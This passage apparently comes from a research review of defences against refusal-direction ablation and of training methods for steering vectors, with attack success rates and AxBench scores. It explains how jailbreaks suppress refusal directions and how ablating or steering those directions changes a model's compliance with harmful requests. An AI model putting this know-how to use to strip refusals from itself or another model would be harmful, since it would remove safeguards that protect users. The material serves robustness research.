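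The results suggest that ablating everywhere does not necessarily make a model overcautious. Fail-closed training removes its directions at every layer and token for harmful prompts, as DeepRefusal does at p = 1, yet it preserved compliance much better on most models. A likely reason is that it treats harmless prompts separately.

A cleaner experiment compared removing all the directions found so far during training with removing only the latest, and changed nothing else. On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate was one-fifth as high when all of them were removed. On Llama 3 8B, the researchers ablated the ten training directions from the finished models and tested both models on ordinary harmful requests. The model trained with all directions removed gave harmful replies 1 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the other. When training removes only the latest direction, the model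 can fall back on an earlier one and never has to develop an independent alternative.

The ten directions differed in importance. When added one at a time to the activations for harmless prompts, five lowered compliance below 80 percent, and three of those lowered it below 10 percent. The last five hardly appeared in the model's activations on harmful prompts, so later rounds may have produced refusal mechanisms that a single direction doesn't capture. Jailbreaks also weakened the first five directions unevenly. Two of the attacks reduced the first two directions by 53 to 58 percent but the next three by only 25 to 45 percent. This uneven suppression is a plausible reason that redundancy helped.

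A researcher could randomize ablation during training by finding several working refusal directions and removing a random subset at each step, much as dropout removes random units. This would train the model under different partial failures, instead of removing all the directions every time. A fair test would use the same directions, training data and total amount of ablation for both methods.

### Sampling the strength while training a vector

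Randomness can also help train the steering vector itself, with the model's weights held fixed. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS), which uses gradients to train a vector with two effects. Adding the vector makes the model prefer a reply containing the target concept over an ordinary one, and removing its direction reverses that preference. At each training step, the researchers add the vector at a random strength, which for Gemma 2 is one of ten values between 2 and 20. After training, they test a range of fixed strengths and use the one that works best for each concept.

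Wu and colleagues report that results varied much more between training settings when they did not sample the steering strength. RePS also scored higher than ordinary language-model training, but they sampled the strength for both, so this comparison does not measure the effect of sampling.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful comparison. It trains one strength together with the vector, instead of sampling the strength, and uses the trained strength afterwards. The table gives AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, for vectors trained with an ordinary language-model objective and added at every token.

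| Strength during training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Sampled | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Learned with the vector | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |

The apparent need to sample strengths rests on a comparison with a fixed strength of 1, whereas the ten sampled values for Gemma have a mean of 11. The kind of optimiser used in these experiments changes the vector's entries by a roughly fixed amount at each step, so the displacement αv changes about 11 times as fast at strength 11 as at strength 1. Training at strength 1 may simply have been too slow. Wu and colleagues chose the sampled strengths so that the steering displacement would be about as long as the model's activations. Neither paper reports a baseline with the same average strength, which would be a vector trained at a constant strength of 11.

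The learned strength did better without any random draws. With a preference objective like the one in RePS, it beat sampling on two of the three models and scored slightly lower on Gemma 2 9B (0.886 against 0.892). It needed no search over strengths for each new vector, although Bao and colleagues tuned its starting value and learning rate beforehand. The best results came from a large starting value and a faster learning rate for the strength than for the vector. Sampling therefore seems to be one way to get the scale of training right, but probably not the best one. Sampling might still produce vectors that work over a wider range of strengths, which these scores don't measure.

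Wu and colleagues also tried randomly sampling the steering direction while the model generated text, and adding noise to the direction during both training and use. Adding noise was one of the changes that slightly improved performance, but they considered the overall gains from such schemes negligible.
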